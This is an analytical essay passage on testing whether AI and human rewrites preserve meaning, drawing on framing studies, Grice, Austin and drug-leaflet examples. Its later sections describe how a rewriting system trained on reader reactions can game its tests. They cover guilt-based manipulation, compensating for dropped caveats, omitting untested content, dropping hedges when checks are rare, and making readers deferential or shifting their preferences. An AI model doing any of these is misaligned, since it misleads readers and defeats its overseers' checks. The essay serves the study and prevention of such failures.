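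Holmes and colleagues also measured how well participants could infer a fictional journalist's beliefs from sentences of this type. Those who were better at it were more likely to favour the group that the report had used as the standard, as one would expect if the effect comes from understanding language well. This is only a correlation, but it held after the researchers accounted for several other social and reasoning skills.

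### "200" or "at least 200"

Information leakage is a less certain explanation of the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie call the evidence for it strong for descriptions of a single thing, such as the beef, but less clear for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

A different explanation, from Mandel (2015) in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, is that the two versions may not state the same facts. In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most".

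If at least 200 people will be saved, anywhere from 200 to 600 could survive, but if at least 400 will die, no more than 200 can. On this reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Mandel found the framing effect only among people who read the number as "at least", but they chose that reading themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

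He also tried stating both halves of the outcome, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Only 24% then read the number as "at least", and the framing effect disappeared. But this wording also reminds readers of both the survivors and the dead, so the more balanced emphasis might explain why the effect disappeared.

Adding only the word "exactly" is a cleaner test. When Mandel did this in another study, with about 38 people per group, the gap in support for the certain option between the two versions fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in his classes. Across two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly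 200 people, but only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

So Mandel's reading probably explains some people's choices, but most of the effect seems to occur without it. Some of the rest may well be the inconsistency that Tversky and Kahneman described.

A tester can partly separate these possibilities by running the belief version of the test alongside the action version. The tester could ask readers how many of the 600 they expect to survive and which programme the author seems to favour. If answers to the first question differ between the two wordings, the rewrite has changed what readers take the facts to be, and if answers to the second differ, it has changed their view of the author. A checker who only confirms that 200 and 400 add up to 600 would miss both changes in belief. If the beliefs match and the choices still differ, the wording has influenced the decision in some other way,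 or the tester has left out an important question.

### Why an effect on readers is not yet a meaning

Two wordings may mean the same thing even if readers really do form different beliefs from them. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argued against the philosopher C. L. Stevenson's idea that meaning is a tendency to produce effects. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if people with a certain attitude tend to use it and its audience tends to acquire that attitude. These tendencies also had to come from conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication.

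Grice's first counterexample to Stevenson is a man putting on a tail coat. People tend to do this when they are going to a dance, and anyone who sees him will tend to believe he is going to one. But putting on the coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" the way a sentence does. If Stevenson excludes the coat because nobody uses it to communicate, he is relying on the idea he set out to explain.

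In his other example, telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe that Jones is tall, although "athlete" doesn't mean "tall". A system might rewrite "Jones is an athlete" as "Jones competes in sport", and readers of the new version might imagine someone slightly shorter. If the question set includes Jones's height, the rewrite could fail even though the original never mentioned height.

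Grice's own account is that to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend it to produce an effect in an audience, and must intend the effect to come about partly because the audience recognises that intention. He compared showing Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mr. X's wife with showing him a drawing of the same thing. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident, so showing it to him doesn't mean anything in Grice's sense. The drawing would make him suspicious only if he realised that someone drew it to inform him and wasn't just doodling, so the drawing does mean something.

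He also required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If someone blushed automatically whenever he recognised that another person had made a special grunt to make him blush, the grunt would still not mean anything.

This makes information leakage harder to classify. The surgeon who wrote "10% die" may not have intended her choice of words to tell patients anything. If so, her wording revealed her opinion of the operation as spots reveal measles, and that opinion was not part of what she meant. A rewrite that hides it removes information without changing her message. People often want such a rewrite. For example, a nervous job applicant who asks for a more confident letter presumably doesn't want it to show that he is nervous.

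Grice also excluded a message's further consequences from its meaning. If a speaker gives someone information in order to get him to do something, that action is not part of what the information means. In the engineer's note, "The new pump may be leaking" is meant to produce a belief. If a colleague orders a replacement as a result, the order is a further consequence. "Check it before Friday's run" is an instruction, so the intended effect is the action itself. Grice's account therefore supports testing the first sentence by what readers believe and the second by what they do.

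Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, made a related distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and what he brings about by saying it. Someone who tells a skater that the ice is thin is warning her, and he may also alarm her or get her to stop. Austin called the warning an illocutionary act, and alarming her or getting her to stop perlocutionary acts. As a rough guide, a speaker can say "I warn you that" but not "I alarm you that". One can establish whether someone gave a warning without finding out whether it alarmed anybody.

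Austin held that almost any utterance can have almost any effect in the right circumstances, whether or not the speaker intends it. This is another reason not to treat every reaction as content. But he admitted that some cases don't fit his classes. One is insinuation, which seems to rely on convention even though nobody says "I insinuate that". The rewritten announcement that the treasurer resigned "one day before the annual audit began" is an insinuation, or at least reads like one. Catching such changes was one of the main reasons to ask readers.

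### One instruction, reworded

Suppose a hospital's discharge leaflet contains this sentence:

> Return to the hospital if the wound turns red.

A polite rewrite, a frightening one and one that readers trust more might look like this:

> We would be grateful if you could return to the hospital if the wound turns red.

> Watch out for redness in the wound, and rush back to the hospital if you see any.

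> Should redness develop at the wound site, return to the hospital.

The polite version makes some patients feel better about the hospital. For both Grice and Austin, this is only a by-product. But the polite wording also makes the instruction sound closer to a request, and some patients may conclude that returning is optional. By Austin's distinction, the hospital is now doing something different in saying the sentence. On Grice's account, this also counts as a change in meaning, provided patients think the hospital worded the sentence that way to leave them a choice.

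In the frightening version, the writer uses "rush" to tell patients to hurry, and readers will recognise that intention. A patient who calls a taxi at 3 a.m. instead of going in after breakfast is therefore responding to a change in the message. The same word can also make a patient sleep badly for a week even though they follow the instruction correctly, but that is a by-product of the wording.

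Suppose patients trust the last version more because "wound site" sounds medical. Austin would treat the extra trust as an effect of making the statement, not as part of the act of making it. The trust also fails Grice's condition, because patients would probably trust the sentence less if they recognised an intention to impress them. But if they infer that a doctor wrote it when a receptionist did, they have a false belief about the source of the advice. The Supreme Court might not dismiss this as style, because in the *Masson* case it treated what readers infer about a speaker as part of what a quotation conveys.

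Grice's distinction also suggests an experiment. A tester could tell some readers that software had picked the wording at random from several options. If the two versions had the same effect on those readers, the original difference probably came from what readers inferred about the writer's choice. If the difference remained, the words were probably affecting readers more directly, as an ugly image might. The experiment wouldn't separate what the writer intended from what she let slip, and readers may not be able to ignore a hint even when told it is accidental.

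### Whether every rewrite loses something

The software engineer Sophie Alpert wrote a policy on AI writing for engineers at her company, Clay, and published it in June 2026 as *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*. She argued that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning of your writing" (Alpert, 2026). On this view, a rewriter without a detailed idea of what the author was trying to say will lose information. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the argument with approval.

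Taken literally, the first claim is hard to refute, because any rewording changes which words the writer appears to have chosen, and some reader could draw a different conclusion from them. The surgeon's case also supports her explanation, since the system could not know whether the surgeon had a reason to mention deaths. But if every rewording changes the meaning, an author's own second draft does too. Alpert encourages authors to spend time making their documents clearer, so a change in meaning is not always a loss.

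In data compression, "lossless" means that one can recover the original file exactly. Most photographs online use lossy compression, which people accept because they can't see the difference or don't need the missing detail. Losses in a rewrite can also be acceptable if they are small enough for its purpose. The chatty pump note makes a leak seem slightly more likely than the original does, but an engineer who needs the pump checked by Friday can accept that. Alpert's policy is also less strict than its title, since it allows engineers to use AI for drafting and proofreading as long as they take responsibility for every sentence of the result.

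A tolerance only helps with losses that someone has thought to measure. Alpert says that technical specifications and reports on past failures often serve as "proof of thought", because writing them makes the engineer work through the problem. Readers of a rewritten report could learn the same facts but misjudge how well its author understands them, and testing them on the failure would not reveal that mistake.

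Someone therefore has to decide which responses count, which brings back much of the difficulty that asking readers was meant to avoid. A tester who asks how likely the leak is, but not how worried the engineer sounded, has already decided that the likelihood is content and the worry is tone. Philosophers haven't settled the question for him. Even for pairs like "75% lean" and "25% fat", it is open to debate whether the information conveyed by the choice of wording belongs to the meaning of the words or only to their use. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) uses such pairs as a case study of where that boundary lies. The tester can at least write down his decision before he sees the rewrite, so that the engineer can object if the worry was the point of the note.

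## How the verdict depends on the readers and the purpose

Even when a tester has decided which responses count as content, the same rewrite can pass with some readers and fail with others. Suppose a drug leaflet contains these sentences:

> Dizziness is a common adverse reaction. Cases of liver failure have been reported very rarely.

A system puts them into plainer words:

> Between 1 and 10 in every 100 people feel dizzy. Very rarely, this medicine makes the liver stop working.

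The table gives invented credences for a pharmacist, a patient and a journalist who hopes to find a scandal.

| Reader | "A patient will feel dizzy": original | "A patient will feel dizzy": rewrite | "The drug causes liver failure": original | "The drug causes liver failure": rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Patient | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Journalist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

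In European leaflets, "common" means that between 1% and 10% of people get the side effect. The pharmacist knows this, and her opinion about the liver comes from medical journals, so the rewrite changes neither of her answers. The patient thinks a common side effect is one he may well get, and the rewrite corrects him. He already assumed that the drug causes everything on the list. The journalist has looked up the official meaning of "common", but he noticed that "have been reported" leaves open whether the drug is the cause, so he takes the rewrite as an admission that it is.

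With a tolerance of 0.05 on each question, the rewrite passes with the pharmacist and fails with the patient and the journalist. But the patient has lost a false belief, while the journalist has gained one that the original didn't support. A test with patients alone would miss the journalist's problem, because patients never noticed the hedge that the rewrite dropped.

Averaging over all readers gives an even worse result. Suppose the leaflet's 1,000 readers are 900 patients, 90 pharmacists and 10 journalists. The average change is 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 on dizziness, but only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 on the liver. The test therefore rejects the rewrite for its correction and doesn't detect the unsupported claim. A larger sample wouldn't help, because 0.007 is the true average. Each journalist may also matter more than other readers, since one newspaper article can reach far more people than the leaflet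 does.

The rewrite could be required to pass separately with each group that matters, but by the earlier estimate each group would need about 430 readers for each of the two versions. Recruiting 860 people is impossible for a group such as hostile journalists. A more practical test for such a group is to ask a lawyer or a press officer for the most damaging conclusion that the text supports. One such conclusion is enough to reject a rewrite, though failing to find any proves little. Libel courts avoid the problem by imagining a single reasonable reader, but the manufacturer has to deal with the reactions of everyone who actually reads the leaflet.

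### When readers misunderstand the original

Real patients make the same mistake about side effects. In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 45% thought that "common" side effects were likely or very likely to happen to them, even though each term came with a number. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants instead saw a frequency and chose a word for it. For a risk of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official term. Letting patients choose the words would not fix the leaflet, because people will call quite a small risk common, yet many expect to get a side effect that a leaflet calls common.

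The assumption about the liver is also realistic. Mühlbauer and Mühlhauser (2015), in *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets*, noted that patients often assume the drug causes the listed side effects, and that German and British leaflets contained no explicit statement to the contrary.

A test that takes its baseline response from such patients would penalise a rewrite for correcting either mistake, just as it would penalise the simplified texts whose readers understood more. The Google study of those texts, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, shows how large the problem can be. When people could look back at the text, those with the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and those with the simplified version 48.2%. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would give 20%. More than half of the baseline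 answers were therefore wrong. On excerpts from biomedical papers, probably the closest to a drug leaflet, simplification raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The researchers suspect that some of their paid participants rushed, so people who need the information might understand the originals better. (The study reports 4,563 participants, but the counts in its tables add up to 4,813, perhaps because some people took part in more than one subject area.)

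Better answers don't prove that the simplified texts were accurate, though. The biggest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines two kinds of lung damage. The original passage also calls the disease "increasingly recognized", but the simplified version says it is "becoming more common". These claims differ because doctors can get better at spotting a disease even if no more people have it. A patient learns more about the lungs from the simplified passage, but a health official who wants to know whether the disease is becoming more common could be misled.

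The way the researchers tuned their system may have made such errors more acceptable. They scored each candidate instruction by rating the readability of its output from 1 to 10 and subtracting a tenth of an error score. Each untrue addition added 4 to the error score, so it lowered the instruction's score by 0.4. One extra point of readability therefore outweighed two untrue additions. The researchers based these weights on their own judgement of how serious each error was, and a drug regulator would probably choose different ones.

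Readers of the simplified texts also became more confident, including readers of the biology and literature texts, though the paper doesn't list those subjects among the ones where accuracy improved. Asking patients whether they feel they understand a leaflet is therefore a poor substitute for asking them what it says.

### Choosing the baseline

A tester could take the baseline from actual readers of the original, from well-informed readers, or from what the author wanted readers to conclude.

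Actual readers are the right choice when continuity matters more than correctness. Suppose a hospital rewords a pain questionnaire halfway through a study. To compare answers from before and after the change, the researchers want patients to understand the new questions as they understood the old ones, misunderstandings included.

For a leaflet, well-informed readers make more sense, but they bring their own knowledge. A pharmacist who knows the drug could answer questions about dizziness sensibly without reading the leaflet. The Google researchers excluded people with a background in a text's subject because their pilot studies suggested that experts might answer from what they already knew. A tester who wants experts can add a group of them who answer the questions without seeing either version. If this group does as well as the others, the tester can't learn anything about the text from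 the experts' answers.

Informed readers may also have no settled answer for a rewrite to preserve. According to *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, reliable data on whether a drug causes a side effect are often impossible to get if it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. A well-informed reader of the sentence about the liver would therefore stay unsure, and a good rewrite should leave patients unsure too. Both versions in the example instead leave patients with a credence of 0.90.

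For an email or a personal essay, the natural baseline is what the author wanted readers to conclude, because he is the authority on what he was trying to say. But a drug's manufacturer may want patients to conclude that hardly anyone feels dizzy, and "A few people feel a little dizzy at first" might well convince them. The author's wishes are a safe baseline only if someone checks them against the facts. It also helps if the author writes down the answers he would accept before he sees a rewrite. The Google researchers similarly wrote their questions and answers without seeing the simplified texts.

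With an answer key like this, the tester can compare readers' answers for each version with the correct answer as well as with each other. Patients' answers about dizziness are far from the key when they read the original, but match it when they read the rewrite. On the liver, the journalist is doubtful after reading the original and nearly certain after reading the rewrite, which adds no evidence. A test that only compares the two versions would count both changes as failures.

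There is a good case that the manufacturer is to blame for the patient's mistake, even though "common" has an official definition. The patient expects to feel dizzy, and so leaves the pills in the cupboard, whether or not the manufacturer meant to tell him that. One writer can also clarify the wording with much less effort than thousands of readers would spend working it out. And if "I meant it in the technical sense" always excused a writer, dishonest writers could use it too, since nobody can check what they meant.

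No writer can prevent every misreading, so it is fair to hold him responsible only for the foreseeable mistakes of people in his intended audience who read attentively and in good faith. Many patients are such readers, and surveys have made their mistake foreseeable. The journalist isn't reading in good faith, but the rewrite does say that the medicine makes the liver stop working, so anyone could read it the same way.

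A rewriting system could point out that patients often misread "common" and suggest the official range in its place, rather than silently correcting the original. The manufacturer, which is responsible for the leaflet, would then make the decision.

### Effects a rewrite is meant to change

Many rewrites are supposed to change how people respond. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) arranged online chats between 1,574 people, each paired with someone who disagreed with them about American gun laws. In some chats, a GPT-3 assistant offered one partner three rewordings of a message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that people can legitimately disagree, and one was just more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds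 of the time.

People whose partners had the assistant felt more understood and respected, by about 4 percentage points on the researchers' scale. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents in general. Argyle and colleagues found no sign that the assistant changed anyone's opinion on gun laws, and no lasting effects when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

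Like the more polite email, these rewordings would fail a strict reader-response test. The tester therefore needs to divide the question set into a list $K$ of responses to keep and a list $C$ of responses to change. If $\bar c(q \mid T)$ is the average answer to question $q$ after text $T$, the rewrite passes when

$$|\bar c(q \mid R) - \bar c(q \mid O)| \le \varepsilon_q \ \text{ for } q \in K \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_q \le \bar c(q \mid R) - \bar c(q \mid O) \le u_q \ \text{ for } q \in C .$$

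The limits $\ell_q$ and $u_q$ set the smallest and largest change that the author wants. Without an upper limit, a message that should sound a little friendlier could end up sounding like an apology.

For the chats, $K$ should include what the writer thinks about gun laws and how firmly. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewordings stayed on the same topics, but a rewording can stay on topic and still reverse the writer's position, as when "ban handguns" becomes "never ban handguns". The accepted rewordings contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced, and a few hedges can make a firm opponent of gun control sound undecided. The researchers had already surveyed participants about their own views, so they could have asked each partner to guess the other's views and compared the guesses with the survey answers.

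Making a message less hostile can also easily change its content. In *Detoxifying Online Discourse*, Bose, Perera and Dorr (2023) tried to make Reddit posts less toxic while keeping the author's intent. In their first example, a woman writes that she has had two abortions, regrets nothing and won't be shamed. The rewrite changes "cupcake" to "my friend", but it also says, "You should be ashamed of your own choice." That is hardly less hostile, and it undermines her argument against shaming people.

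Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise of political messages. Together, these changes made high-quality replies about 1.6 to 2 times as likely, with no evidence that they changed political attitudes. This is encouraging for online debate, but a system that adds willingness to compromise to a real person's message changes more than its tone, because it makes an offer on that person's behalf.

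The lists also let whoever writes them decide what counts as a successful rewrite. Helping more patients find the dose in the leaflet, or find it sooner, is a reasonable goal. But a manufacturer could also list "worry about the liver" as a response to reduce, and a rewrite that buried the warning would then count as a success. Patients would be safer if a regulator had to approve the list.

### The case for exact claims

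For scientific writing, there is a case for preserving the claims themselves and ignoring readers' responses. scriptorium's *Semantic preservation* (2026), a design document for tools that edit research manuscripts, calls those responses the wrong target and proposes rules that software can check. Every statistic must stay the same, character for character, and every citation must remain. Claims must keep their strength, so changing "suggests" to "shows" counts as changing the claim. The tools also give the author a list of every claim they modified.

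Such rules protect details that most readers skip. If an edit changes "p < 0.05" to "p < 0.5", a result that passed the usual threshold no longer does. Five hundred people who skim the paper might answer every question as before, but a researcher who later combines its results with those of other studies will use the wrong number.

scriptorium describes the reader's response as an emotional one, though, which is not what the belief version measures. Exact rules can also preserve a misunderstanding. If they protected "common" as an official term, the leaflet would go on misleading patients. And the rule about the strength of claims is harder to apply than the others, since, as the document acknowledges, software has most difficulty detecting changes in hedging. That is the kind of change that misled the journalist. It also leaves open whether the rules are enough to guarantee that the meaning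 survives.

The two approaches work better together. For the leaflet, software can check that the doses match exactly, while a test with patients shows whether they understand how likely the side effects are.

### The same text for other readers, or in another place

A biomedical researcher may read a vaccine paper for its methods and statistics, while a family doctor wants to know which patients should avoid the vaccine. Cachola and colleagues expected automatic scores to fall when a summary suits the wrong reader. To test this, they had a model rewrite summaries for an undergraduate, a journalist and an expert. Several scores from one judge model rose instead. Many word-overlap scores just met the pass mark, a rank correlation of −0.4, but this means little because a random ranking of the four versions has a 9 in 24 chance of doing at least as well.

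In a second experiment, 20 volunteers, including researchers and nurses, asked questions from their own work and chose between summaries that answered them. When the stronger of two models wrote the summaries, the volunteers tended to prefer the version tailored to their background, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). No automatic score predicted their choices much better than chance, even when the judge model was given a description of the reader. So a tester can't assume that a model told to act as a pharmacist will respond like one. The two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Prometheus-7B, were far from the strongest models available in 2026, and newer ones may do better. The volunteers also reported only which summary they preferred, and people can prefer a summary that misleads them.

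The response can also change when the text and its readers stay the same. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people the descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. About half the participants saw the summary before the reviews, and the rest saw it after. Everyone rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage. The researchers estimated that attitudes shifted towards the summary by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

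Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. The summary changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. Asking readers what influenced them is therefore unreliable. The effects may be smaller in real shops, because Wang and colleagues edited the summaries to be wholly positive or wholly negative, and participants only imagined buying the products for a friend.

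If the same holds for leaflets, the plain version has more influence when a pharmacy website prints it above the official one than below it. The official wording might still correct a false impression, as the reviews did, but only for patients who read that far. A tester should therefore show the rewrite in the position where patients will find it.

A label saying that AI was involved can also affect the verdict. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. The participants couldn't reliably tell whether a language model had written or edited an abstract, but their beliefs about whether one had affected their ratings. A leaflet that passes without a label might get a different response once the website adds "simplified by AI".

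### Readers nobody can test

The manufacturer can find out who reads its leaflet today, but the most important reader of a contract may be a judge settling a dispute ten years later about something neither side foresaw. The ruling could depend on whether one clause says "shall" or "may", and nobody would have known to include that clause in the question set. The PICO compressor had the same weakness when it kept what people needed to judge a car's price but changed the car's colour.

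An old leaflet can also gain such readers. Suppose patients sue the manufacturer, and the court needs to know when the manufacturer first accepted that the drug harms the liver. If the archive has only the plain version, the manufacturer seems to have known from the start, although it had only a handful of reports at the time. The tests with patients did not reveal this problem, because patients blamed the drug whichever version they read.

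Historians are even harder to plan for, because they often want details that the author thought unimportant, such as which words a company used for its customers. To serve every future reader, a rewrite would have to let readers answer every question the same way they would from the original, and only the original wording can be relied on for that.

Contracts in two languages often name one version as binding. Publishers can treat rewrites the same way by keeping the original, linking to it and stating which version is binding. Patients can then use the plain leaflet, and a court can still read in the original that cases of liver failure "have been reported".

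## How rewarding readers' reactions can reward manipulation

A company can train a rewriting system much as PICO trained its image compressor, by rewarding each rewrite according to how readers react to it. The system then learns to write whatever is rewarded, whether or not it keeps the content.

### Matching a response or moving it

Suppose a charity has its appeal letter rewritten, and 20% of people who read the original donate. A movement target rewards a text for pushing readers towards a chosen belief or action, so the reward here would be the share of readers who donate, $p(\text{donate}\mid R)$. With a matching target, the reward would be

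$$-\big|\,p(\text{donate}\mid R)-p(\text{donate}\mid O)\,\big|,$$

which is highest when 20% of the rewrite's readers donate too.

If a faithful rewrite gets 20% and one that makes readers feel guilty gets 35%, the movement target favours the guilt-inducing version by 15 points, and the matching target favours the faithful one by the same margin. The matching target therefore guards against manipulative writing, which language models can produce. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a model acting as judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies about public policy when the researchers explicitly steered the model that wrote them, and in 8.8% when the steering was not explicit. The most common cues were appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups.

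The safeguard also works against manipulation that uses only true statements. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. A fact-checker would find no errors in a travel guide that did this, but a matching target would penalise it if fewer of its readers flew.

A matching target doesn't make the rewrite better than the original. If the original is a scam email, the highest-scoring rewrite deceives just as many people. The safeguard can also fail when a company rewards something else as well. If the charity accepts any rewrite within 5 points of the baseline response and rewards donations among those, the system will aim for the top of that range, 25%. Subtracting the gap from the reward, and weighting it more heavily than donations, removes this incentive.

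Even without such a leak, a matching target can reward a harmful rewrite because it scores readers' responses but not how readers reached them.

### The same credence from different evidence

Suppose a health newsletter contains these sentences, and a system shortens them:

> A large trial found that the new tablet helps people sleep. An older, smaller trial found no benefit.

> One trial suggests that the new tablet may help people sleep.

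The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the tablet works than if it doesn't. Readers start at even odds. In the original, the large trial has a ratio of 3 and the caveat about the older trial has a ratio of 1/2, so the odds become $1 \times 3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$, which is a credence of 0.6. The rewrite drops the caveat and weakens the evidence from the large trial to a ratio of 1.5, so its readers also end up at 0.6.

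This is compensation, or restoring the baseline response by other means after part of the content is lost. Readers who are asked only whether the tablet works respond the same way to both texts, but their responses differ once they learn something new.

| What readers learn later | Readers of the original | Readers of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The journal retracts the large trial | 0.33 | 0.50 |
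| The journal retracts the older trial | 0.75 | 0.60 |

After the first retraction, readers of the original still have a reason to doubt the tablet, while readers of the rewrite are back where they started. (The table assumes that people stop counting a trial once they hear of its retraction, which real readers may not fully do.)

A system can learn to manipulate readers without any plan to deceive them. Readers' final odds depend only on the product of the likelihood ratios, so every rewrite with the same product gets the same score. Among these, a small reward for brevity is enough to favour a version that leaves out a caveat.

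A test of what readers do can also miss lost content when another change offsets the loss. Suppose a hospital leaflet lists three danger signs, and 30 of every 1,000 patients come back. A rewrite that lists only one sign but sounds much more alarming might also bring back 30, but some of them would be well, while patients with the omitted signs would stay at home.

AI safety researchers face a similar problem with sensors. A plan can produce reassuring readings because all is well or because someone has tampered with the sensors. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether training could use the difference between the mechanisms behind these two cases. People testing a rewrite are in a better position because they can question its readers.

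One useful question is, "If the large trial turned out to be worthless, how likely would it be that the tablet works?" The two groups should answer 0.33 and 0.50, a gap large enough to fail the rewrite. Another is, "What counts against the tablet?" Only readers of the original will have read an answer.

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the tester needs to ask only one "what if" question about each. If they interact, as two trials from the same laboratory might, the tester also has to ask about combinations, and ten pieces of evidence have 1,023 combinations. People also aren't very good at answering such questions. The shoppers who underestimated how much an AI summary had influenced them would probably have explained their reasons poorly.

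The rewrite should therefore also have to pass a test that compares it with the original text. Two-way entailment would detect that the older trial is missing. But a system trained to pass both tests could put the older trial in a footnote that few people read, and compensate for its absence from the main text as before.

### Only the questions on the test

Readers of a rewrite can also answer every tested question correctly, and for the right reasons, even though the rewrite has lost everything else. The PICO compressor, for example, lost the colour of cars when people only had to judge their price.

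Suppose a company trains a system on thousands of drug leaflets and always asks patients about the dose and the danger signs, but never about how to store the medicine. Leaflets without storage instructions are shorter, so patients may find the dose more easily and answer better. The system will then learn to leave out storage instructions, even though it never sees the questions, because its rewards show which omissions don't worsen patients' answers.

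One remedy is to wait until the rewrite is finished, then write new questions about how it differs from the original and put them to new readers. The system can't have tailored the rewrite to these particular questions. However, if the results are used to train the system, it can learn the question writer's habits.

For example, suppose that the system gets a reward of 0.1 for readability when it drops a hedge, and a penalty of 2 if a hidden question reveals the loss. If the question writer asks about hedges in one text out of fifty, the expected penalty is only 0.04, so the system scores higher by dropping hedges everywhere. The company could raise the penalty above 5 or ask about hedges more often, but someone would first have to know that hedges were going missing.

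The company can also keep some questions out of training and use the answers to see what the system has lost, though those answers then can't improve it. The blog post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the general point that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

### Readers who stop checking

Suppose a consent form sets out the risks of a knee operation, and 70% of patients agree to the operation after weighing those risks. A rewrite keeps every risk but puts them all in a dense paragraph, after a warm opening that assures patients their surgeon has already considered the risks for them. Again 70% agree, but many of them do so only because the form seemed to recommend it.

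A matching target can favour this rewrite because obedient readers are easier to match. Patients who weigh the risks bring their own fears and priorities, and small changes in wording can affect them unpredictably. Patients who defer to the surgeon mostly react to the recommendation, so the system can adjust the recommendation's strength until exactly 70% agree. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in recommender systems, which choose what to show people online and can do better if their users become more predictable.

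People who rate a model's answers during training may be vulnerable in the same way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that training on such ratings may lead the model to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

As with the shoppers, asking patients whether the form influenced them isn't reliable, and some people tend to say yes to any question like that. A better remedy is to show them the original afterwards and count how many change their decision. A second group should read the original twice, because people sometimes change their minds on a second reading. If 25% of the rewrite's readers switch and only 8% of the second group do (invented figures), the rewrite probably led many of its readers to miss something the original conveys.

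This check can also detect changes that cancel out, as in the union letter example. If readers of the rewrite then saw the original, members of both factions would probably change their answers, and the tester could see each person's change.

The count can be low even when the rewrite is harmful, because first impressions can last, and patients who came to trust the hospital after reading the rewrite may only skim the original. It can also be high when the rewrite is harmless, because a confusing original can lead people to abandon a correct answer. The tester needs an answer key to tell the difference.

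Another approach is to warn people while they read. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics and uses shifts in people's beliefs to judge whether the disclosure helps. Such a warning might work for the consent form's warm opening, but patients won't learn about a risk they haven't read from a label on suspicious wording.

### Readers who change with use

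People who read a system's rewrites every day may gradually change as readers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. For example, a recommender can predict clicks better by learning what people like, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Rewriting can also change how readers respond to the original text. Suppose the newsletter's system drops the older trial without compensating. Readers of the rewrite reach odds of 3, or a credence of 0.75, while readers of the original reach 0.60. The gap of 0.15 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. But after a year of newsletters without caveats, perhaps only one reader in five still pays attention to them. Readers of the original then average $0.2\times0.60+0.8\times0.75=0.72$. The gap is now 0.03, so the same rewrite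 passes.

No study has shown that AI rewriting does this to people's attention, but there is evidence that regular use of AI changes people in other ways. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Only some of the models adapted to the person, and several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a model can also change which tasks people bring to it.

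Writers' own styles can also change as they use AI. In the simplest model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), each use moves an author's style a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the AI's version of it. If that fraction were a tenth and the AI's version stayed the same, the author's style would cover 65% of the original distance in ten uses. Her later originals would then already resemble rewrites, so comparing each original with its rewrite would show little change.

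*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related danger, "preference laundering", where a system gradually shapes people's wishes to suit its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes.

### A group that never sees the system's texts

The obvious remedy is to take the baseline from people who have never read the system's output. In the newsletter example, they would still reach 0.60 after reading the original. The tester would again see a gap of 0.15 between this baseline and the 0.75 that regular readers reach after reading the rewrite.

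Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried something similar with simulated users. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. For comparison, they also estimated the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would change if recommendations were random. They then trained a recommender to serve each user's current preferences, his initial preferences, and the preferences he would have developed under random recommendations.

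The table shows the engagement each recommender achieved, judged by the preferences of each version. A "short-sighted" recommender considered only the next choice.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
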